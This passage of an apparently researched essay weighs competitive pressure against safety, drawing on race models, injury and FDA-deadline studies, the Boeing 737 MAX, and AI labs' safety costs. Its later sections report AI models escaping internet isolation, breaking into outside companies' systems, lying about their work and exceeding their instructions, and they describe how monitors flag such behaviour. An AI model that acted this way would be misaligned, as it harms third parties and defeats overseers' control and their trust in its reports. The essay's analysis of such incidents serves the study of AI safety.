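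The first row of the table is an assumption. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan imposed the 50 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap when removed first, 20 percent when removed second and 44 percent on average. If the chance is below about 12 percent, the labs would race at least as fast as Gan assumes even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though Gan argues that the figure should be higher for a rapid takeoff. Because nobody knows the true numbers, the contest's share could be anywhere from zero to nine-tenths.

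A single careful lab achieves little in this model. If one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. Requiring all the labs to spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety does only slightly better, lowering the chance to 54 percent, because they put everything else into research.

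Adding labs speeds up the race. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two labs to 81 percent with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for firms that share a fixed pool of resources, where dividing the pool among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. In the paper's model, once the market exceeds a critical size, firms race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off.

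### People and language models in an artificial race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play such a contest for money. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe to move one step forward or Unsafe to move one and a half, and Unsafe usually paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

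Only the winner faced a risk from having made unsafe choices. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing all earnings from the race, depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

The prize made a tiny lead very valuable. Two players who always chose Safe for nine rounds would earn 59 units each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. Even in the 90 percent group, one Unsafe choice would carry only a 10 percent risk of losing everything, so that player's expected earnings would rise to about 99 units.

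Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that people's attitudes to risk would predict their choices, but neither prediction held. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing that people didn't behave as the original model implied.

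They then searched the data from 338 players for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. Players whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had more than twice the odds of choosing it themselves, in an analysis that controlled for their own last choice and their position.

The effect of falling behind is much less certain than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step behind was associated with about 34 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis included each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again were lower for those further behind. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though the difference could be due to chance.

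Every group faced a rival under the same rules, so the experiment can't show that competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. It also had no shared catastrophe, since a player's Unsafe choices could destroy only that player's earnings. And people playing a 20-minute game for a few pounds may behave differently from managers who answer to investors and regulators.

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models. Over the first five rounds, the rate at which seven models chose Unsafe ranged from 17 percent (GPT-5-nano) to 83 percent (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite), compared with 56 percent for people. The models also responded differently to being behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risk when last, but if the prompt described its executive as tolerant of risk, it took more risk when leading.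 Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. A model's choices may therefore reflect the wording of the prompt or a misreading of the race rather than a strategy.

### How well the models fit real firms

All of these theoretical models assume that a firm can move faster by being less safe. If customers refuse to buy an unsafe product, competition can instead push firms to be safer, as in Tsoy's model of firms that buy a language model from a common supplier. Both effects can occur in the same industry. Buyers of driverless cars want both safety and performance, but *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* notes that a company still gives up safety for performance when it lets the same car leave the motorway for city streets.

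The other main assumption is that all firms would share in a catastrophe. This gives each firm a reason to care about its rivals' safety, but it also lets each firm ignore most of the harm it causes. An ordinary accident can hurt one firm and spare its rivals. When California suspended Cruise's permits, Cruise lost its market while Waymo kept expanding. A firm whose rival may be ruined by an accident has a reason to stay careful and wait, which models of a shared catastrophe leave out.

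*Racing to the Precipice*, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* and Gan's paper also treat the race as a contest for one final prize, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models earn profits throughout. In today's AI market, a lead is valuable but temporary. Anthropic overtook OpenAI among American business users in 2026, and many businesses pay both companies. A firm that can win customers back with its next model loses less by being careful now. That would change if AI began to improve itself so quickly that the leader could never be caught, as in one of Kokotajlo's scenarios.

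### What would make a small lead worth less

In Gan's model, if a head start were worth half as much, racing labs would cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50 to 8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent.

Sharing the prize can reduce the value of a lead. Under a Windfall Clause, AI firms promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues add this promise to the model in *Racing to the Precipice*. With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader normally chooses a safety level of 0.25. If the winner must donate half the prize to causes that all the firms like fairly well, so that each firm values the donated half at 80 percent of what it would be worth to win and keep, losing matters less and the leader raises its safety level to 0.45. The leader also benefits, because it values the partly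 donated prize at 90 percent of the original but is much more likely to receive it. Its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.41.

The promise works only if every competitor signs, and a winner with enormous profits might be powerful enough to break it. But Bova and colleagues find that firms have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous.

Labs could also publish their discoveries. If every lab released its findings on capability immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced to. A lab could still gain a head start by delaying publication or keeping research private. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings to speed up.

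A binding limit on speed does not change the value of a lead. If all the labs obey it, their relative positions stay the same, but each could still improve its odds of finishing first by secretly going faster. The limit therefore works only if inspectors can detect cheating before it produces a large lead. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race.

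## Safety at firms that just need to reach a target: evidence from other industries

Few companies build leading AI models, and they have had too few serious accidents for researchers to compare their accident rates. Older industries have thousands of firms and official counts of injuries. For some of these firms, the reward also rises sharply over a small range of performance, because they must meet an earnings forecast, a lender's conditions or a regulator's deadline.

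### Earnings forecasts and workplace injuries

Every quarter, financial analysts forecast the earnings per share of large American companies, and a small miss can sharply lower a company's share price. eBay's share price fell 22 percent after its earnings came in one cent per share below the forecast for late 2004, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Suppose a company with 100 million shares, each worth $30, is heading for a one-cent miss that would lower its share price by 5 percent. It could protect $150 million of market value by finding another $1 million of profit, for example by postponing safety training.

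Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested whether companies in this position have more injuries. They matched injury reports that workplaces sent to the federal safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), between 2002 and 2011 with the parent companies' financial results. The sample included more than 35,000 yearly reports from workplaces belonging to 868 companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. They compared companies that met the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents with companies that missed it or beat it by more. Earlier research had found that companies in the first group are the most likely to have managed their earnings to reach the forecast.

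The median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 employees at companies that narrowly reached their target and 3.69 at the others, a difference of 55 injuries a year for a company with 10,000 workers. After adjusting for other differences between the companies, Caskey and Ozel estimated that the rate was about 12 percent higher at those that narrowly reached their target.

These companies had more injuries when their output per employee was higher and when they cut discretionary spending. Employees who hurry tend to skip precautions, and those who work longer hours get less rest. The evidence on spending is indirect because companies don't publish what they spend on safety, so the researchers had to use discretionary spending, a much broader category.

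The main weakness is that Caskey and Ozel inferred the pressure on a company to meet its earnings forecast from whether it narrowly did so. A company that cut corners on safety and still missed by a cent counts as part of the comparison group, which would hide some of the effect. But managers at companies that regularly beat their forecasts by a cent may also drive their staff hard all year, whatever the forecast, which would make the effect look larger than it is.

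Thomas, Yao and colleagues avoided part of this problem in a 2022 study of pollution. According to UCLA Anderson Review, they found that companies released 15 percent more toxic chemicals when they were close to analysts' earnings forecasts than when they were comfortably above them or too far below to catch up. Neighbours bear most of that harm, so it is an externality.

Within a company, the harm may fall on the workers with the least power to object. Foster School of Business' *When Companies Scramble to Meet Earnings Targets, Who Pays the Price?* describes a study comparing worksites with the same parent company, state and industry. In years of earnings pressure, the chance of a detected safety or wage violation was 18 percent above the baseline at sites where a quarter of frontline workers were non-white, and 54 percent above it at sites where 60 percent were. Sarah McVay, one of the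 researchers, thinks managers can raise a site's output through such violations only if enough of its workers feel unable to refuse. But inspectors don't detect every violation, and they may look harder at some sites than at others.

Analysts can also make companies safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) reports that firms followed by more analysts have fewer injuries and that their managers are more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. Analysts may therefore both pressure companies to meet a target and monitor how they meet it.

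### Shortage of money and the value of lost output

A firm below its usability threshold usually earns little, so it might neglect safety simply because it is short of money. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) used government data from 2002 to 2009 to study how companies' finances affect injuries at 25,380 American workplaces owned by 2,251 companies. Injuries at a workplace were 5.6 percent higher the year after its parent company's debt rose by 22 percent of the parent's assets (one standard deviation).

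Something else, such as bad management, could raise both debt and injuries, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked at three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety. The estimates in the table are for a change in yearly cash flow equal to about 15 percent of assets.

| Event | Workplaces affected | Change in injury rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax cut on profits brought home from abroad, 2004 | Those of companies with foreign profits | 8.7% lower | Not statistically significant in one of two models when compared within industries |
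| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Those of companies with large debts about to fall due | 11.9% higher | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
| Rising oil prices, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces of oil producers | 8.4% lower | Only 150 workplaces, from 19 companies |

The tax cut and the credit crisis changed cash flow by less than a third of that amount, so their effects on injuries were only about 2 and 4 percent. Each of the three comparisons has a different flaw, so the same mistake is less likely to explain all of them.

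Cohn and Wardlaw also estimate, very roughly, that an injury costs the company about $99,000 in higher wages, lost working time and insurance. At that rate, the 55 extra injuries at a company with 10,000 workers would cost it $5.4 million. A manager who saved $1 million on training to meet a forecast would lose the company money overall, but most of the injury costs would come after the forecast had passed.

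Loan contracts create a sharper threshold than a general shortage of cash does. Many set financial limits, called covenants, and let the lender intervene if the borrower breaks one. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) links such interventions to more injuries, which it attributes to the cost-cutting that lenders demand. This evidence is about firms that have already broken a covenant, so it doesn't show what firms do to avoid breaking one.

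None of these studies separates the effect of a lack of money from the effect of the reward for extra output. Mining makes that possible because when the price of a metal rises, a mine has more cash to spend on safety but also loses more income whenever it stops work to make something safe. If an hour's repair reduces output by ten tonnes of ore, the mine loses $700 in sales when ore sells for $70 a tonne and $1,400 when the price doubles.

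Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, found that injuries and safety violations at American metal mines rose substantially when prices went up. Events that gave mines more cash without making their output more valuable lowered injuries. This is the closest match in these industries to a steep value curve, because the mines became less safe when lost output became more expensive, even though they could afford more safety. However, a price rise makes every tonne more valuable, not just the last few. Higher prices could also have raised injuries by leading mines to hire inexperienced workers, who get hurt more often.

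### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A deadline creates a similar jump in the reward for speed. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return has promised to decide most applications by a deadline, now usually ten months for a standard drug and six for a priority one. If it misses too many deadlines, the agency could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees. But once a drug is late, the agency has much less reason to hurry, because that drug can no longer count towards the goal.

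In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn of Harvard reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to receive a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. One of the late approvals was Vioxx, a painkiller that left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, as CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* notes.

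The FDA disputed the figures at once. Its deputy drug director, Douglas Throckmorton, said the agency had tried and failed to confirm them, according to In Vivo Blog's *FDA's Roadside Bombs and Insurgents* (2008). Carpenter published corrected numbers that summer. The table combines the original figures, from MM+M, with the corrected ones, from KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

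| Share of drugs with a serious safety problem | Approved just before the deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 14% of 97 drugs | 3% of 216 drugs |
| Corrected study | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The correction reduced the gap from almost fivefold to threefold. The result depends on few drugs, since 15 percent of 88 is about 13 and 5 percent of 226 is about 11. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said many more were missing from the FDA's own records.

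The two sides disagreed about how many drugs were approved just before the deadline. Throckmorton said that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In the corrected study, only 28 percent were approved in the last two months before the deadline.

Even with perfect data, haste might not be the cause of later problems with drugs approved just before a deadline. Reviewers may approve straightforward drugs early and argue about the doubtful ones until time runs out, in which case the problems come from the drugs themselves. The FDA's drug chief, Janet Woodcock, said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse one.

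Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, tried to answer such objections using data on 1,034 drugs approved since 1950. They first showed that deadlines change when the agency acts. After the six-month limit took effect, a priority drug still under review was eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the rate had dropped almost twelvefold. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed.

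They then compared the safety records of 337 drugs, controlling for the disease, the number of earlier treatments for it and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the analysis left out obvious differences between drugs and contained clear errors. After cleaning the data and adding controls, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, so he had a stake in the answer, but the objection is hard to dismiss because there were few withdrawals.

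Other evidence comes from deadlines that no law imposes. Drug agencies around the world approve unusually many drugs at the end of the month and the end of the year. A Cato Institute research brief (2021) puts the implied loss from laxer screening in these periods at roughly $1.2 billion to $8 billion a year. A drug's chemistry doesn't depend on the calendar, which weakens the idea that these approvals look worse only because the drugs are more difficult. Reviewers could still settle their most doubtful cases in December, however.

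*Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) reports 26.7 new warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs approved after the 1992 law, compared with 21.2 before it. This simple before-and-after comparison is less informative because the kinds of drugs that companies developed and the FDA's readiness to issue warnings could also have changed over those decades.

The FDA evidence is about whether people who lose something by being a day late will accept more risk to be on time. It doesn't show how a company would behave, because the FDA doesn't sell drugs. The early results on timing are strong, but the results on safety are much weaker.

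### The Boeing 737 MAX

Investigators of the Boeing 737 MAX had access to contracts and internal messages, which can show what managers knew when they made a choice, as statistics can't. Boeing was under heavy pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo, and it sold the MAX as an update that pilots of the older 737 could fly after a short computer course, without simulator training. Skipping the simulator saves airlines money because they don't have to take pilots off their schedules and pay for sessions.

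The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, decided whether to require simulator training for the MAX. In 2011 Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on every MAX if the FAA required the training, according to the House committee report that AirInsight quotes. CBS News puts the total for that contract at up to $400 million. A single new feature could therefore trigger the whole discount if it worried the FAA enough to require the training.

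The MAX had such a feature in MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions and relied on a single sensor. The committee found that Boeing avoided presenting MCAS as a new function because that would invite closer scrutiny and possibly simulator training. Engineers asked about repeated activations and the reliance on one sensor, but Boeing dismissed their questions or did not investigate them thoroughly. Within hours of approving a redesign of MCAS, the FAA let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

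A failed sensor set off MCAS, the Boeing 737 Max's automated flight-control software, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators around the world then grounded the 737 Max, as Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) recounts.

In January 2021 Boeing settled a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion to compensate airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a $243.6 million penalty. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. One of them had learned in 2016 that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the FAA believed, but neither pilot corrected the mistake. The group then left MCAS out of its report on training.

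The two accounts disagree about who was responsible. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the Democratic majority's staff wrote, has chapters on pilot training and production pressure and blames the company's management as well as the FAA. The settlement, whose wording Boeing negotiated with prosecutors, states that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers did not facilitate it. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots in 2022.

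The Boeing case is the clearest outside AI in which a company kept quiet about a danger while a large reward depended on a regulator's yes-or-no decision. It doesn't show how often such rewards lead companies to keep quiet. Investigators opened Boeing's files because two planes had crashed, and nobody has searched the files of manufacturers with similar contracts whose planes didn't crash. The discount also didn't cause the worst engineering mistake, which was relying on one sensor. That was dangerous whether or not pilots trained in a simulator, although training might have helped them respond.

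Boeing also had far more to lose than to gain. The settlement alone was more than six times the largest discount in the Southwest contract, and the grounding stopped deliveries of its best-selling plane. Either the people involved greatly underestimated the risk, or they thought mainly about their own goals for the programme.

### When firms protect a valuable reputation

Under the theory of franchise value, a company with large future profits should take more care than Boeing did. Airlines are a natural place to test this because crashes are so visible. Cohn and Wardlaw cite studies by Rose (1990) and by Dionne and colleagues (1997) that found fewer serious accidents at airlines with higher operating margins. Beard (1992) found that trucking companies with higher stock-market values had fewer violations in roadside inspections.

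Profitable airlines may be careful because they have more to lose, but they can also afford newer planes and better maintenance. Accidents may also have caused some airlines' low profits. Dionne and colleagues found some evidence that debt affects accidents, but only at airlines that owed more than they owned. The owners of these airlines have little left to lose, as the theory requires, but they also have the least money to spend, so either could explain the finding.

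Reputation also fails to protect quality that passengers notice straight away. Phillips and Sertsios (2013) found that airlines in financial distress lost or delayed more baggage and had fewer on-time arrivals.

Caskey and Ozel have more direct evidence that customers can reward safety. The link between earnings pressure and injuries was weaker at companies that did a lot of work for the government, which often refuses bids from firms with poor safety records. The link was also weaker where unions were strong and where injuries raised insurance costs more.

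Investors who plan to sell a company may also want a good safety record if they expect buyers to inspect it. According to UCLA Anderson Review, injury rates fell in the two years after private-equity firms bought public companies. This incentive could explain the drop, but so could no longer having quarterly forecasts to meet.

### How far the comparison carries

Analysts, lenders and regulators set exact targets, so managers know how far short they are. An AI company near its usability threshold has to guess how far short it is, because customers differ and often can't say how good a product must be until they have used it. The company therefore can't cut safety spending by just the amount it needs. This may make cuts less tempting, or it may lead the company to make one cut after another in the hope that the next will be enough.

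The type of target also affects which safety measures a firm has reason to cut. A company one cent short of its earnings forecast gains far more than a dollar from each dollar it saves, so it has a reason to cut even safety work that costs only money. A company whose product is near a usability threshold loses the most from a drop in performance, so it has more reason to cut safeguards that make the product worse. The earnings studies are therefore better evidence about training budgets than about such safeguards, for which the mining study is a better guide. The drug studies are the closest match for a safety test that delays a launch.

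Customers can also notice failures that investors can't. The buyer of an AI agent will see some of its mistakes, while an analyst can't learn about warehouse injuries from a company's earnings. These industries are therefore a poor test of the opposite prediction, that a steep payoff rewards safety. Government contracting is an exception, and there the harmful effect of the target was weaker.

The measured effects on injuries are also modest, mostly between 2 and 15 percent. They were measured on ordinary accidents at firms with established rules, insurers and inspectors, so we can't use them to estimate how much risk an AI developer would accept. But they make it reasonable to look first for cuts in the safety work that customers and regulators can't see.

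## What AI developers have given up for safety

AI developers publish much less about what they give up for safety than older industries report about injuries. The evidence comes from research papers, launch announcements and accounts of incidents, usually written by the company that made the sacrifice. A company that wants credit for caution has a reason to make its sacrifices look large.

### What safety training does to a model's reasoning

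OpenAI's engineers encountered the performance tax in 2022, when training InstructGPT to follow instructions also made it worse at some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. They recovered much of the loss by mixing in text from the original training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the trade-off back to earlier image classifiers, which became less accurate when researchers trained them to resist manipulated pictures.

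Safety training can greatly reduce the accuracy of models that reason at length before answering. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports the effects of training s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, separately on two sets of safety examples. Training on SafeChain lowered its average accuracy on reasoning tests by 7.09 points. Training on DirectRefusal lowered it by 30.91 points but did more to stop harmful answers. Two other models trained on DirectRefusal lost about 15 points each on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

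A developer that chose SafeChain over DirectRefusal would keep almost 24 more points of reasoning accuracy, but its model would give more harmful answers. Near a usability threshold, that trade would be tempting. The developer could also look to the better methods that researchers have found.

One explanation for the loss of reasoning ability is that people or other models wrote the safety examples in a style unlike the trained model's own, so learning from them changes more than how the model handles dangerous requests. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests this by rewriting the examples to resemble the model's own output. Compared with training on the original examples, average reasoning accuracy improved by 30.2 percent for the DirectRefusal set and 21.2 percent for another set, while the models stayed as safe. Models also lost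 more reasoning ability when the examples were further from their own style, which supports the explanation. Because the comparison is with training on the original examples, these gains don't show that the loss was eliminated.

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes a different method, which first teaches the model to reason about safety, then picks training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally rewards answers that a program can check. The paper counts only losses of reasoning ability as a tax, so a model that reasons better after safety training has a tax of zero rather than a negative tax.

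These figures don't measure how much capability leading developers give up for safety. The *Safety Tax* experiments added safety training after the model had learned to reason, whereas a company can train for both from the start. A loss of 15 or 30 points would ruin most commercial models, so no company is likely to have accepted one. The figures are better evidence of how much capability a poor method can remove than of the loss that safety requires.

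### When the safer model is the better product

The alignment tax was negative for customers who preferred InstructGPT, because alignment training made the model more valuable to them. OpenAI appealed to the same preference when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On the launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company called the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and told customers they could delegate work to it with more confidence.

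The page supports this with a test of what a model does when its task is difficult or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards customers get, went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra also scored higher on computer use, with 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes for Sol.

So capability and alignment improved together from one model to the next. But this doesn't measure the alignment tax, because GPT-6 Astra might have scored higher without its alignment training. OpenAI also designed the test, ran it and published the result. Even a perfect score doesn't rule out occasional overstepping. If the test had 100 trials, a model that overstepped 3 percent of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing them all.

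In GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, judgement lagged behind intelligence. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports mostly negative reactions from users, who found that the model could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what they wanted. Early testers complained that it got stuck in loops and stopped before finishing the work, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026). OpenAI replied that some testers had missed last-minute improvements, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the models still needed to become nicer to work with.

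If these users are typical, many customers are already on the flat part of the value curve for raw intelligence and would pay more for a model that does what they intend. That would give OpenAI a commercial reason to improve one kind of alignment. But people who post reviews in the first week are not a random sample. Even a model that does exactly what its user intends can help that user harm someone else.

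### The computing power that safeguards use

OpenAI has published the clearest estimate of how much computing a safeguard requires. In August 2026 it began to require a new monitoring system whenever its more capable models used tools during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which use more computing and can alert staff. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the system adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used by the work it monitors, though this varies greatly between kinds of work.

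*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes the computing power used for monitoring as "a fifth of the machine". That is too high, because monitoring adds 20 percent only to the work being monitored. If that work takes up 30 percent of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring adds 6 percent to the total.

Monitoring costs a company with spare computers mostly electricity, but a company without any has to turn customers away. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan in September 2026 because GPT-6 Astra was using so much of its capacity. If a group of computers could serve 120,000 of these subscribers without monitoring, a 20 percent overhead would reduce that to 100,000, and the company would give up $48 million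 a year in subscriptions. OpenAI did not blame monitoring for the freeze, but any computing power it used for monitoring was unavailable for new customers.

Filters can also block harmless requests. In early 2025, Anthropic tested a set of filters designed to stop attempts to trick Claude. The filters raised running costs by 23.7 percent and refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, though the increase in refusals was small enough to be due to chance. At a million requests a day, a real increase of that size would mean 3,800 more refusals daily. The damage depends on who is refused. A student may rephrase the question, but a security company whose agent refuses in the middle of a job may change suppliers.

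OpenAI made a similar adjustment before releasing GPT-6.2. Its tests had found the new models easier to trick than their predecessors, so it changed the point at which they refuse high-risk requests, which partly solved the problem (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). To measure how much usefulness this sacrificed, one would have to know how many legitimate requests the models now refuse.

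### Money and staff

Figures for money and staff are much weaker. The best-known is OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to a new alignment team over four years. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to that amount. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team, and Leike, who had helped lead it, had left and publicly complained that safety had taken second place to products.

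*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI "shifted resources towards safety" after a security breach in the summer of 2026, but that description doesn't include an amount. The company also moved safety and alignment work to its new secure computers first, while many other projects waited. This shows that safety work had priority for a few weeks, but not that it received much of the budget, since a small project can go first without using much money.

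Even with better accounts, it would be unclear what counts as safety work. A researcher who trains a model to report its mistakes honestly is doing safety work and also making the product easier to sell. A monitoring system can count as safety, security or the ordinary cost of running a service. Two companies with identical staff could therefore report very different shares of work devoted to safety. Gan's race model had to assume that labs use 5 percent of their computing power for safety, and there is no good way to check that number against the published record.

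In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude had broken into real companies' systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the search for more cases. The company searched about 481 million records of the model's activity for signs of internet access, then had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. If reading each record cost five cents, this second stage cost $460,000. The search found no further incidents of similar severity, though an earlier, narrower search had missed a case.

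### Training pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI's largest known sacrifices in 2026 were of time. In July, an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

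| When in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| July | Staff use of a new long-running model | While it rebuilt the safeguards |
| Summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on August 18 |
| September 20 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until October 1 |
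| September 28 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled |

The July pause in staff use followed separate incidents, which OpenAI turned into new tests. OpenAI found that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. The September stoppage began when an agent practising web searches found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work ran for two and a half hours before anyone stopped it, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞, 2026).

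In August, OpenAI had told staff to respond to any likely breach of a critical boundary with a pause unless they could rule the breach out within 30 minutes. Staff either considered this case less serious or missed the target. By November, OpenAI could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but that doesn't reduce the time it takes someone to decide to give the order.

OpenAI described the stoppages as expensive, writing in August that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not give a sum or say which products were delayed. GPT-6 Astra went on sale on September 3, just over two weeks after that statement, but outsiders cannot tell whether it was late without seeing the original schedule.

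Going by the refund company example, a halt in improvement costs a firm the most when its model is just below a usability threshold. OpenAI was already selling capable models when it paused, so it kept its existing income. The pause might still have delayed a model that could do valuable new jobs, but confirming that would require OpenAI's own sales forecasts from July.

These pauses also followed failures. The first breach had already harmed another company, and OpenAI would have had to answer to customers, regulators and its own staff if it had carried on as before and another breach had followed. Its actions after July show that it would give up weeks of training once the danger was plain. Its decision before July to save computing power by leaving some models unmonitored is better evidence of how it weighed a risk that nobody had yet seen.

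OpenAI has since made some of these sacrifices permanent. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. The company now trains its most advanced models offline and monitors everything they produce in research. It also uses its strongest models to attack its own barriers, and *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they found new routes to the internet. An offline model can't practise on the live web, so engineers have to build an imitation of it. While they do that, they are not improving the product, unless the imitation also turns out to be better for training.

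### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed a high level of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back.

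OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent test of the two predictions, because the model may have been close to a usability threshold. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that it was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. An agent that can work without a person checking each step can be worth far more than one that almost can. If a steep rise in value always outweighed safety concerns, we would expect OpenAI to have released the model.

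But customers would have been paying for an agent they could leave unsupervised, and a company can't do that with one that lies about its work or opens accounts without permission. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the Associated Press the model had become more persistent and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour. The same persistence that gets an agent past an obstacle can get it past a restriction. So the cancelled model may have been capable enough to cross the threshold but not reliable enough, in which case OpenAI gave up less income than it seems.

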